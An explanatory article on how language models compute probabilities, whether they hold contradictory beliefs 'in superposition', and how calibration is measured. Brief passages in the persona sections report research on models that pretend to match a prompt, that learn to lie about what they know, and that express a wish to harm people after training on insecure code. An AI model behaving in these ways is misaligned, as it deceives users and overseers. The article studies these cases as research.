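# Do AI models hold contradictory beliefs in superposition? How language models represent uncertainty and how calibration is measured

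## How a language model computes probabilities, and what a contradictory belief would be

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes the probability of each word or piece of a word that could come next. Chatbots write their answers by repeating this step many times. Those answers sometimes make conflicting claims about the world, so people ask what the model believes, if anything. A popular reply is that it holds several contradictory beliefs at once, "in superposition", but people use that phrase for several different claims. To judge any of them, we need to know where the model's probabilities come from and define contradiction strictly enough to exclude ordinary uncertainty.

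### From a question to an answer

Take the question "What is the capital of Australia?" The answer is Canberra, though plenty of people would guess Sydney.

The program first splits the question into tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model takes in and produces. Different models split text in different places. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on explaining language models' internals to non-experts. Each token becomes a vector, or list of numbers, which several dozen successive layers then transform. The numbers the model computes at each layer are its activations.

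At each token position, the layers share one running vector, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that each layer reads from and adds to, so the stream is always the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers so far have added. Attention, one component of each layer, moves information from earlier positions to later ones, which is how the vector at the end of the question comes to reflect the word "Australia". The stream holds hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, and whatever one layer writes stays there until another layer removes it. Nothing in this design prevents the stream from carrying information that favours Canberra and information that favours Sydney at the same time.

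After the last layer, the model compares the vector at the final position with a learned vector for each token in its vocabulary. The result is one raw score per token, called a logit. Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular, so a formula called softmax turns them into probabilities:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over all tokens, and T is the temperature, a setting that whoever runs the model can choose. Suppose there are only three candidate answers, each a single token, with invented logits of 2.0 for Canberra, 1.0 for Sydney and 0.8 for Melbourne. At T = 1 the exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 2.226, which sum to 12.333. Dividing each by the sum gives 0.60, 0.22 and 0.18. Other temperatures give other probabilities from the same logits:

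| Temperature | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| 1.5 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.23 |

A low temperature piles probability onto the leading answer and a high one spreads it out, but the order never changes.

The program then picks a token. It can always take the most probable one, or it can sample, which means drawing a token at random according to these probabilities. It appends the chosen token to the text and runs the whole computation again for the next. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, point out that under fixed conditions everything before the draw is deterministic. (In commercial services, how the computers batch requests can change the probabilities slightly.) So a chatbot that answers Canberra on Monday and Sydney on Tuesday need not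 have changed in between. At T = 1, a hundred draws from the same probabilities would yield about 60 Canberras and 22 Sydneys.

Softmax outputs always sum to 1, so raising the probability of "Canberra" lowers the total probability of the other answers by the same amount. A single next-token distribution therefore cannot contain a contradiction. Evidence of a contradiction has to come from a second question or from the activations.

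The probabilities also depend on how the model was trained. A base model has learned only to predict text, so it may well continue a quiz question with another quiz question. Post-training turns it into an assistant, usually by having it imitate example dialogues and then rewarding the answers that people or other AI systems prefer. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions and found that post-training changed the information in the activations much less than it changed how the models used that information to answer.

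### Tools for looking inside

Some research tools only observe a model's activations, and others alter them to see what happens to the output.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property, such as whether a sentence is true, from the activations alone. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT* (2020), also reads activations without changing them. It takes the activations of a middle layer and applies the conversion into token scores that the model normally applies only after its last layer. This shows roughly what the model would predict if it stopped there. In GPT-2, a model from 2019, a good guess at the next token often appeared well before the last layer. The lens shows only part of what the activations contain, as nostalgebraist warned, and it fails on some models. Belrose and colleagues could not get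 plausible predictions out of BLOOM or GPT Neo with it, and they built a version with a learned correction for each layer in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023).

Steering adds a vector to the model's activations as it runs, shifting them in a chosen direction. To find the direction, researchers typically subtract the activations under one condition from those under a contrasting one, as *Negative Before Positive* (2026) describes. Patching replaces activations with those from another run. For example, researchers might run the model on "the capital of Canada", copy the activations at one layer into a run on "the capital of Australia", and check whether the answer becomes Ottawa. If it does, the copied activations contain the information that determines the answer.

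Probes can show which information is present in a model, but not whether the model uses it for its prediction, as *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) stresses.

### What would count as a belief

The same gap is the basis of a philosophical objection. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue that a model could store any number of facts and still have no beliefs, just as a dictionary carries information about the world and tracks in the snow carry information about the local wildlife without believing anything. On their account, a belief is correct only if it is true, which distinguishes it from states such as imagining. Falsely believing that you are the head chef of a French restaurant is a mistake, but imagining it is not. The standard for a base model's internal states is whether they help predict text, so a false picture of the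 world would meet that standard if it predicted the text better. They conclude that base models in general have no beliefs, but that a model further trained to be truthful may have them.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give less weight to arguments from training. They reject the related claim that a system built to predict sequences cannot really know anything, because it confuses the system's goal with how the system reaches it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth in at least some domains some of the time. This does not quite answer Hofweber and colleagues, who ask what a state is supposed to do rather than what it does. But experiments can measure only what a state does, so Herrmann and Levinstein's approach is more useful for interpreting them.

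Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions for calling an internal state belief-like, and a state can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

**Accuracy.** On settled questions that the model should get right, the state should mostly match the truth, because otherwise it could not help explain why the model performs well. A probe can easily seem accurate by accident. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that classified common facts with over 80% accuracy, but their test sentences contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had detected something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but was not truth itself.

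A coherent internal state that marks "Paris is in France" as true should also mark paraphrases of it as true, mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and mark compound sentences consistently with their parts. Hase, Kozareva and colleagues found in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) that models with about 100 million parameters gave consistent answers to paraphrases less than 70% of the time. Larger models pass consistency checks more often, according to *The MASK Benchmark* (2025). Coherence alone is weak evidence that a state represents truth, because a state that represented what most Westerners believe would be about as coherent.

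**Uniformity** means that one method of reading the state should work for statements on any subject, such as cities or numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this condition is partly for researchers' convenience. They also cite weak evidence against it from Marks and Tegmark, who found that the direction in activation space separating true from false can differ between affirmative and negated statements about the same cities.

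**Use** requires the model to draw on the state when it produces its output. If researchers push the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, and the model then recommends a newspaper for a walk in the rain, that is evidence of use. Laubrock's experiments show how a model can hold information without using it. Probes could read the truth of negated geographical statements almost perfectly in every model, but several base models answered poorly about those statements until post-training corrected the problem.

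Some researchers think a model's beliefs can be identified without looking inside it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps to predict what the system does. Herrmann and Levinstein preferred internal evidence, partly because models did little besides produce text and because a bet means nothing to a system that nobody can pay. The first reason is weaker now that models run as agents that call tools and edit code, which gives researchers much more behaviour to study. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) tests the use condition by comparing a model's stated beliefs with its decisions.

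A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. A set of credences is coherent if it obeys the rules of probability, one of which is that the probabilities of a claim and its negation must sum to 1.

It is tempting to read the 0.60 for Canberra straight off as a credence, but that number is the probability of a token in a text, and a token is not a claim. Hofweber and colleagues propose a bridge. Ask the model "Is it the case that p?", add up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting ("yes", "yeah", "indeed"), do the same for all the ways of dissenting, and ignore every other reply:

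credence in p = assent / (assent + dissent)

If assent gets 0.48, dissent gets 0.32, and evasions get the remaining 0.20, the credence is 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.32) = 0.6. The method captures only the beliefs that a model's answers reveal, so it would fail on a model that lies. Any test for contradiction must allow the credences in p and not-p to sum to something other than 1, and this method does, because it computes the credence in not-p from a separate question. Hofweber and colleagues expect that a base model trained on sufficiently inconsistent text could give both p and not-p more than 50%.

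### Uncertainty, conflicting facts and contradiction

Let A be the claim that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Three states of a model could lead an observer to report that the model believes both A and not-A.

The model may be unsure, with a credence of 0.6 in A and 0.4 in not-A. Its sampled answers will disagree, but the two credences sum to 1 and describe a single opinion. Similarly, a forecaster who gives rain a 60% chance does not also believe that it will stay dry.

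Or the model may have stored two conflicting facts. It might have a credence of 0.95 in A when asked in the style of a quiz, but only 0.1 when asked in the style of a travel blog, because some of the blogs in its training data had the capital wrong. This is a defect, and it violates Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement that rewording not change the verdict. Within each prompt, however, the model's credences can still sum to 1, and it never treats A as both true and false. It also matters whether the second prompt is a request for the truth. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* notes that models readily take the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. A model playing a character in a story may be wrong about Australia without having stored any error.

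A contradiction in the strict sense requires the model to treat A as both true and false in the same context. For example, its credences in A and not-A might both be 0.9 within a single conversation, even though a credence of 0.9 in A should leave only 0.1 for not-A. If the state also meets the use condition, it should affect what the model does. When planning a single trip, the model might book a tour of the national parliament in Canberra on the assumption that Canberra is the capital, and send the traveller to Sydney for another appointment on the assumption that it isn't.

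There is an argument that only this last pair of credences is defective whatever the facts about Australia. A pair's score is the mean squared distance of its credences from the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0, so lower is better. The contradictory pair, 0.9 and 0.9, scores (0.01 + 0.81) / 2 = 0.41 whether A is true or false, which is worse than the 0.25 that 0.5 and 0.5 would score either way. The unsure model's 0.6 and 0.4 score 0.16 if A is true and 0.36 if it is false, and no other pair does better in both cases. The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that for every incoherent set of credences, some coherent set scores better whatever the facts are. Hofweber and colleagues apply this result to any model that aims at truth.

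Credences can be incoherent without amounting to contradictory beliefs. Credences of 0.6 in A and 0.5 in not-A break the rule because they sum to 1.1, but few people would say that the model believes both. Even credences of 0.9 in each might not show contradictory beliefs, because a model that leans towards "yes" whatever the question would produce the same numbers without holding any view about Australia. Laubrock's analysis separates such a general lean towards one answer from the ability to tell the cases apart, and anyone claiming to have found contradictory beliefs needs to do the same. They also need more than one pair of questions, which is why *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) examines whether a single underlying belief state can predict a model's various outputs.

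## What people mean by beliefs in superposition

In physics, a particle in superposition is in a combination of states until someone measures it. People who write about language models have borrowed the word for several ideas, not all of them about beliefs. It can mean that a model holds many characters at once, stores features that overlap, carries out several tasks simultaneously, keeps several candidate solutions open, behaves like a quantum system, or believes everything in its training data. Evidence for one of these ideas doesn't necessarily support the others.

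### Many characters at once

The idea closest to the popular phrase comes from the pseudonymous writer Janus, who described language models as simulators in 2022. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) defined it in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. A chatbot's replies read like a character's lines, and the conversation so far usually fits many characters. On their account, the chatbot maintains a superposition, defined as "a distribution over all possible simulacra" (simulated characters), and never settles on one. They compare the chatbot to an improvising actor, who works out who the character is as the scene goes along, and to a player of twenty questions who never picks a secret object.

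*Preface to simulacra and simulation selections from the work*, an introduction to Janus's ideas, explains that a model rarely has enough information to identify what kind of process produced the text it is given, so its predictions combine many possible ones. Those processes produce conflicting claims about facts. Nardo (2023), in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, points out that the internet mixes truths with misconceptions, myths, fiction and jokes. A model that predicts such text well should sometimes answer that red angers bulls, because many of the people who wrote it would have said so.

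The arithmetic is ordinary probability. Suppose a conversation fits two characters equally well, a librarian who gets 90% of tricky capitals right and a careless travel blogger who gets only 10% right. The probability that the next answer about Australia is correct is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

Now suppose that the character has just said that the capital of Turkey is Istanbul. (It's Ankara.) Bayes' rule multiplies each character's weight by the probability that this character would have produced the line, then rescales the weights so that they sum to 1. If we ignore wrong answers other than Istanbul, the librarian's new weight is

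(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.1

and the probability of "Canberra" falls to 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. If the character had said Ankara instead, it would have risen to 0.82. A single line about Turkey has changed the answer about Australia, purely because of what it implies about the speaker.

From this reading, Nardo predicts that describing a character as smart and honest will usually improve its answers, but that giving it an IQ of 9000 will make them worse. Only bad fiction describes people that way, and writers of bad fiction have their geniuses make silly mistakes to suit the plot.

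Nardo also conjectured that if a conversation goes on long enough, a chatbot will end up as a character that was only pretending to match its prompt. For example, a prompt that presents a chatbot as hating croissants fits both a character who sincerely hates them and a pretender who secretly loves them. One remark in praise of croissants permanently rules out the sincere character, but nothing the sincere character would say rules out the pretender. Bayes' rule does not support Nardo's conclusion. If both characters start with a probability of 0.5 and the pretender praises croissants in half of its remarks, every remark against croissants doubles the odds that the chatbot is sincere. After ten such remarks, the pretender's probability is below 0.001, and half of all such conversations would never contain any praise, however long they ran. The conjecture needs an extra assumption, for instance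 that the model can read only a limited stretch of text and so loses the early evidence of sincerity.

### Is it just a probability distribution?

As used here, the word "superposition" is a grand name for a probability distribution. Shanahan and colleagues define it as a distribution. Nardo calls the weights "amplitudes", a term from quantum mechanics, but they multiply and add like any other probabilities.

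But it matters what the distribution is over. If a model is uncertain about whole characters, its answers to different questions should be right or wrong together. If it is separately uncertain about each question, they should not. Here are the probabilities for the questions about Australia and Turkey, with the librarian and the blogger weighted equally:

| Answers | Mixture of two characters | Independent uncertainty |
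|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| One right, one wrong | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Both wrong | 0.41 | 0.25 |

In both columns, each answer on its own has a 50% chance of being right, so sampling answers to one question can't distinguish the columns, however many samples we take. The test needs pairs of answers from the same conversation, because each new conversation starts from the original weights.

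Correlation alone would not prove that the mixture consists of characters, because a model might only have learned that mistakes in a text tend to follow other mistakes. The evidence would be stronger if the correlated statements had nothing in common except the kind of person who would make them.

A mixture of characters does not produce contradictory beliefs as long as each character is coherent and the weights stay fixed. The librarian has a credence of 0.9 that Canberra is the capital and 0.1 that it isn't, and the blogger has the reverse. An equal mixture has a credence of 0.5 in each claim, and these sum to 1. But the weights can change with the wording of the question. If "Is it true that Canberra is not the capital?" sounds like something people ask the blogger, and this raises the blogger's weight to 0.7, the credence that Canberra is not the capital becomes 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9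 = 0.66. The credence that it is the capital was 0.5 under the original question, so the two now sum to 1.16, and the model would look incoherent even though both characters are coherent.

Shanahan and colleagues would not call any of these the model's beliefs. In their view, a character can appear to have beliefs, but the system that generates the characters has neither beliefs nor a true voice of its own.

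### The Assistant as a character

Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about base models, but most people now talk to models with extensive post-training. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extended the idea to these assistants in *The Persona Selection Model*. All three work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and they do not claim the basic idea as their own.

*The persona selection model* formally states that pre-training (the stage that produces a base model) gives the model a distribution over personas, including hypotheses about the character called "the Assistant", which might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Like the remark about Istanbul, each post-training example is evidence, in this case about the Assistant. It raises the weight of the hypotheses that predicted it and lowers the weight of the others. The result is still a distribution, which the conversation can shift further.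 The statement explicitly does not assume one coherent persona that stays the same in every context.

The best evidence for this account is correlation between seemingly unrelated behaviors, which a habit of repeating mistakes would not explain. In one experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds. It then answered other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, and said that the United States had 38 states. Bird names and the number of states have little in common except that both answers fit a speaker from that period. In another experiment, a model trained to write insecure code also expressed a wish to harm people. The effect disappeared when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, which doesn't suggest a malicious character when it is written on request.

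Anthropic's *Assistant axis* compared the activations for many characters in three models. In all three, the direction that accounted for most of the variation measured how much a character resembled an assistant, with consultants and analysts at one end and ghosts and hermits at the other. Marks and colleagues report that this direction also exists in the base models, and that pushing activations away from the assistant end seems to make a model forget that it is an AI assistant. This is better evidence than a correlation because the intervention changes the model's behaviour.

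Reading a model's output probabilities as a mixture over authors is less safe after post-training. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user message in which a coin toss would decide the model's next task. Heads meant a harmless probability exercise, and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the result. A pure predictor of text should give heads and tails about equal probability, and across 50 variants of the message the base model typically did. The post-trained model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, which suggests that after post-training, output probabilities are not simply predictions about what some author would write next.

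Marks and colleagues also discuss a contradiction within a single reply. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its reasoning, began its answer by calling it incorrect, then corrected itself and apologised. They attribute this to a strong bias towards answering "no" to yes-or-no questions about simple arithmetic. Their best guess is that the model combined two incompatible versions of the Assistant, one that treats such questions as tricks and one that knows the answer. If they are right, the conflict was over how the Assistant behaves rather than what 3 + 5 equals. The example would then not show contradictory beliefs, for the same reason that a general lean towards "yes" does not.

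A model with several personas could also look inconsistent even if each persona were sincere. Marks and colleagues imagine a model with two personas: Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers trained the model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to play a version of Alice who lies, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob's denial would be sincere, even though the model contains the information. Both versions would produce the same answers, so telling them apart would require looking at the model's activations.

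### More features than dimensions

In research on the internals of models, "superposition" usually refers to a way of storing features. A feature is something a model has learned to pick out in its input, such as furriness or the Golden Gate Bridge. Many researchers think models represent each feature as a direction in activation space. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) explains a 2022 hypothesis by Elhage and colleagues that a layer can store more features than it has dimensions if the features' directions overlap.

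Two dimensions and three features are enough to show how. Draw three arrows on a sheet of paper, 120 degrees apart, and let them stand for cats, taxes and volcanoes:

cats = (1, 0)  taxes = (−0.5, 0.87)  volcanoes = (−0.5, −0.87)

We measure how active a feature is by multiplying the activations by its arrow, coordinate by coordinate, and adding the results. If the text is only about cats, the activations are (1, 0), and the readings are 1 for cats and −0.5 for each of the others. The two negative readings are interference, which arises from fitting three arrows into two dimensions. Many neural networks include a step that sets negative numbers to zero, which here leaves 1 for cats and 0 for the others.

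With cats and taxes both present, the activations are the sum of their arrows, (0.5, 0.87), and each feature reads 0.5 instead of 1. If volcanoes are present too, the three arrows cancel to (0, 0) and all three features read 0. The method therefore works only if few features are active at once. Beckmann and Queloz argue that language meets this condition, since a text about the Eiffel Tower seldom needs quantum physics. Real layers can also hold far more features than this two-dimensional example, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

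Superposition doesn't depend on whether the stored items conflict. A model could store "Canberra is the capital" and "Sydney is the capital" along perpendicular directions, with no superposition, and it could store a consistent encyclopedia along overlapping ones. The strength of a feature also isn't a credence. When a feature stands for a thing, Beckmann and Queloz interpret its strength roughly as how salient the text makes that thing, so strong features for both Canberra and Sydney may mean only that a sentence mentions both cities.

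Beckmann and Queloz treat feature superposition as a working hypothesis that could prove wrong. Much of the evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, additional networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features from a much larger set. Researchers disagree about whether these networks recover the model's own features or partly create them.

### Several tasks in one pass

A model can also work on several tasks at once. In *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) gave models prompts that mixed worked examples of different tasks in random order, with 20 examples of each task. One prompt contained sums answered in digits, English, French or Spanish, and ended with the unsolved sum 91 + 83. Llama-3 70B gave the correct answer in digits a probability of 0.52, and the correct answers in the three languages 0.22, 0.13 and 0.11. Together, the correct answers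 for the four tasks received nearly all the probability.

The model may work out 174 once and be unsure only how to write it. Another set of tasks is more convincing because the answers differ. Each example gave a pair of numbers followed by the first number, the second number or their sum. GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and Qwen-1.5 72B all gave substantial probability to at least two of the tasks in a typical prompt. Their probabilities did not match the mix of examples exactly, and when the tasks were to give the first or last letter of a word, the last letter got almost no probability.

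Xiong and colleagues describe the results with a formula that they themselves call an oversimplification:

P(output | prompt) ≈ Σ P(output | task, prompt) × P(task | prompt)

This is the same sum as in the librarian and blogger example, but over tasks instead of characters. The researchers present their findings as support for the simulator view, and they do support it, but only to a limited extent, because a task is much narrower than a character.

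Models can behave this way without seeing mixed examples in training. Xiong and colleagues trained a small model from scratch to retrieve one of eight characters from a string, and each training prompt contained only one version of the task. When they gave it a prompt with half its examples from each of two versions, it split its probability about evenly between the two answers. They also looked inside Llama-3 8B, where earlier research had found that a single vector can encode the task a prompt calls for. Prompts with mixed examples produced vectors that lay between those of the separate tasks. When the researchers patched in an average of two task vectors, the model gave probability to both answers, but it gave more to irrelevant answers than it did with a real mixed prompt. Averaging therefore explains only part of the effect.

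Once the model has produced the first token of an answer, it tends to stop working on several tasks in parallel and continue with only one, which Xiong and colleagues call "generation collapse". Some researchers hope to avoid this with latent reasoning, in which a model feeds vectors instead of written words back into itself and might carry forward several candidate solutions at once.

A model can do several tasks at once and still be completely certain about the world. The model that splits its probability between "174" and its French equivalent is unsure which task is intended, but both answers are correct. A model can also work on two mutually exclusive solutions without being committed to either, just as a chess player can calculate two moves without believing that both are best.

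### Quantum structure, and believing everything

Some people take the comparison with physics more seriously and claim that models' answers show quantum-like structure, though not that the computer is a quantum device. In quantum theory, each possibility has an amplitude, which can be negative, and an outcome's probability is the squared size of its total amplitude. If two routes to an outcome have amplitudes of 0.5 and −0.5, they cancel and the outcome never happens, although either route alone would produce it a quarter of the time. Ordinary probabilities cannot cancel like that, so the claim is a strong one. Researchers test it with Bell inequalities, which are limits on how strongly answers can be correlated under certain ordinary explanations. Even a positive result would not show contradictory beliefs, because a quantum system's probabilities for "yes" and "no" on a single question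 still sum to 1.

The loosest claim is that a model "believes everything in its training data". That data contains many incompatible statements, some of which were true when written. Shanahan and colleagues give the example of a model that says France are the world champions because its training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup. A model trained later would have seen many texts naming each country as champion.

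The claim has some support, because models do absorb statements from their training data and act on them. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. But those documents all agreed with one another. To show that a model believes everything it has read, researchers would need to find a contradiction in the strict sense wherever its training data disagrees. The ability to write a convincing pamphlet for a flat Earth is not enough, since many people who know the Earth is round could write one too.

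The claims call for different tests:

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A model keeps many characters in play | Answers in one conversation vary together with tone, era and other marks of a speaker, and changing a persona direction changes them all | After allowing for how hard the questions are, one answer says nothing about the next |
| A layer stores more features than it has dimensions | Researchers find more features than dimensions, and each has its own effect on the output | The extra features turn out to be products of the method used to find them |
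| A model performs several tasks in one pass | For a new query, a single distribution gives substantial probability to the answers of several tasks | Each prompt yields one task's answer, and the mix appears only in averages over prompts |
| Latent reasoning carries several candidate solutions | Researchers can read several candidates from one vector, and removing one changes the outcome | The vector holds one candidate at a time, or the others have no effect |
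| Answers have quantum-like structure | Answers break a limit that ordinary probability must obey, in a test where one question cannot affect the answer to another | An ordinary probability model reproduces all the answers |
| A model believes everything in its training data | Wherever the data conflicts, the model affirms both sides in one context and acts on both | The model can recite a false claim, but rejects it when asked for the truth and acts accordingly |

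## How calibration is measured

Ordinary uncertainty could explain many of a model's conflicting answers without contradictory beliefs, but only if the numbers the model produces behave like probabilities. The usual test is calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. Confidence means any numerical estimate of the probability that an answer is correct. It might come from token probabilities, agreement among repeated answers, or a written statement by the model, such as "I am 80% sure."

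Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

A calibrated model should be right on 80% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.8. To check this, researchers need to know each answer's confidence and whether the answer is right.

### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 of its answers a confidence of 0.9, and 48 of those (80%) are right. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.6, and 24 of those (60%) are right. The model is overconfident in the first group and exactly calibrated in the second.

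A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. The example here gives two points, (0.9, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.6). Points on the diagonal indicate calibration, points below it overconfidence, and points above it underconfidence. Real models produce many confidence values, so researchers sort the answers into bins, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and plot the average confidence and accuracy of each bin. As Guo and colleagues warn, the diagram doesn't show how many answers each bin contains, so a large gap between confidence and accuracy may come from only a few answers.

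The expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to a single number. It averages the gaps between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

For the example, this is 0.6 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 0.4 × |0.6 − 0.6| = 0.06.

A second model could get the same 72 answers right but have a confidence of 0.72 in every answer. It would be perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to check. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that using a model's overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer can push ECE towards zero.

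### Proper scoring rules

The Brier score is harder to fool. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), the same measure that scored the pairs of credences about Canberra. For the first model it is

(48 × 0.01 + 12 × 0.81 + 24 × 0.16 + 16 × 0.36) / 100 = 0.198

The constant model scores 0.202, slightly worse. (Some papers add up the squared differences for every answer option, which gives a scale from 0 to 2, so Brier scores from different papers are not always comparable.)

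When the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the score in 1950, he remarked that forecasters could not game it, as *Classifier Calibration* (2021) recounts. The reason takes one line of algebra. If an answer has a probability q of being right and the reported confidence is p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and (p − q)² is zero only if p = q, so only an honest report gets the best expected score. A scoring rule with this property is called strictly proper. According to *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026), the forecasting researchers Winkler and Murphy defined proper scoring rules this way in 1968.

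Some sensible-looking scores reward exaggeration. Suppose we used the absolute difference between confidence and outcome instead of its square. For an answer with a 0.7 chance of being right, the expected penalty would be 0.42 for honestly reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 for reporting 1.

Log loss, which language models minimise when they learn to predict text, is another strictly proper score. For an answer given with confidence c, it is −ln(c) if the answer is right and −ln(1 − c) if it is wrong. A wrong answer scores 2.30 at confidence 0.9, 4.61 at 0.99 and infinity at 1, whereas the Brier score never exceeds 1.

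Proper scores mix two virtues, and it is often useful to separate them. In 1973 Murphy split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, here 0.6 × 0.1² = 0.006. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy of 0.72, here 0.6 × 0.08² + 0.4 × 0.12² = 0.0096. Uncertainty is the constant model's score, 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.2016. The total score is miscalibration minus resolution plus uncertainty, or 0.006 − 0.0096 + 0.2016 = 0.198. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extended this kind of split to all strictly proper scores and to questions with more than two outcomes.

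The constant model has no miscalibration and no resolution, while the first model has some of both. Relabelling every 0.9 as 0.8 removes the first model's miscalibration and lowers its Brier score to 0.192. This is the lowest Brier score that relabelling can achieve, which *Calibeating* (2022) calls the refinement score.

Guo and colleagues used ECE as their main measure, and many later papers did the same. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) shows that a method can lower calibration error while making predictions much worse. An earlier study had praised a method for correcting image classifiers because it achieved the lowest calibration error. The method sorts the probabilities for each category into bins and replaces each probability with the observed frequency in its bin. Resin tested it on seven classifiers that sorted small pictures into 100 categories. The miscalibration part of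 the Brier score fell from 0.039 to 0.003 on average, but the full Brier score worsened from 0.327 to 0.865, and accuracy fell from 78% to 48%. (Resin reports these Brier figures multiplied by 100.)

### Ranking answers with AUROC

Sometimes only the order of the confidence values matters, for example when a person has time to check just the ten least certain answers. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) depends only on this order. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

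The first model has 72 right answers and 28 wrong ones, which make 2,016 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 48 × 16 = 768 pairs, and the two are tied in 960. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (768 + 480) / 2,016 = 0.62.

*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC because models' stated confidence is often on the wrong scale, and because agreement among a few sampled answers can take only a few values. Halving every confidence value would leave AUROC unchanged, so it doesn't measure whether those values match actual accuracy.

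| Model | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence of 0.9 or 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.198 | 0.596 | 0.62 |
| Confidence always 0.72 | 0 | 0.202 | 0.593 | 0.50 |
| Every 0.9 relabelled as 0.8 | 0 | 0.192 | 0.569 | 0.62 |

The first model has a better Brier score than the constant one but a worse log loss, because log loss penalizes the 12 mistakes at 0.9 more heavily. The relabelled model is best on both. Under any proper score, a model gets its best expected score by reporting the probabilities it actually holds, but two proper scores can rank flawed models differently. It therefore makes sense to report several measures, as *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) does with accuracy, ECE, the Brier score and its parts, and log loss.

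### What goes wrong with ECE

Another problem with ECE is that it depends on the choice of bins. Suppose that 50 answers have a confidence of 0.82 and 36 are right (an accuracy of 0.72), while another 50 have a confidence of 0.88 and 49 are right (0.98). In each group, confidence differs from accuracy by 0.10. With ten equal bins, a common choice, all 100 answers fall between 0.8 and 0.9. Their average confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so the overconfidence in the first group cancels the underconfidence in the second and the ECE is 0. With the 15 bins that Guo and colleagues used, a boundary at 0.867 separates the two groups and the ECE is 0.10.

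Narrower bins prevent such cancellation, but they contain fewer answers, which makes the ECE too high. If a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers with a confidence of 0.7, exactly seven will be right only 27% of the time. On average, the measured accuracy will miss 0.7 by 0.11 through chance alone. ECE uses absolute values, so a chance miss above 0.7 in one bin cannot offset a chance miss below the stated confidence in another. With 1,000 answers in the bin, the average miss would be about 0.012. In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) tested many ways of estimating calibration error on data where they knew the true value. Some methods used the same answers both to learn the accuracy at each confidence and to measure the gap. For yes-or-no predictions, most of these methods overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of trials.

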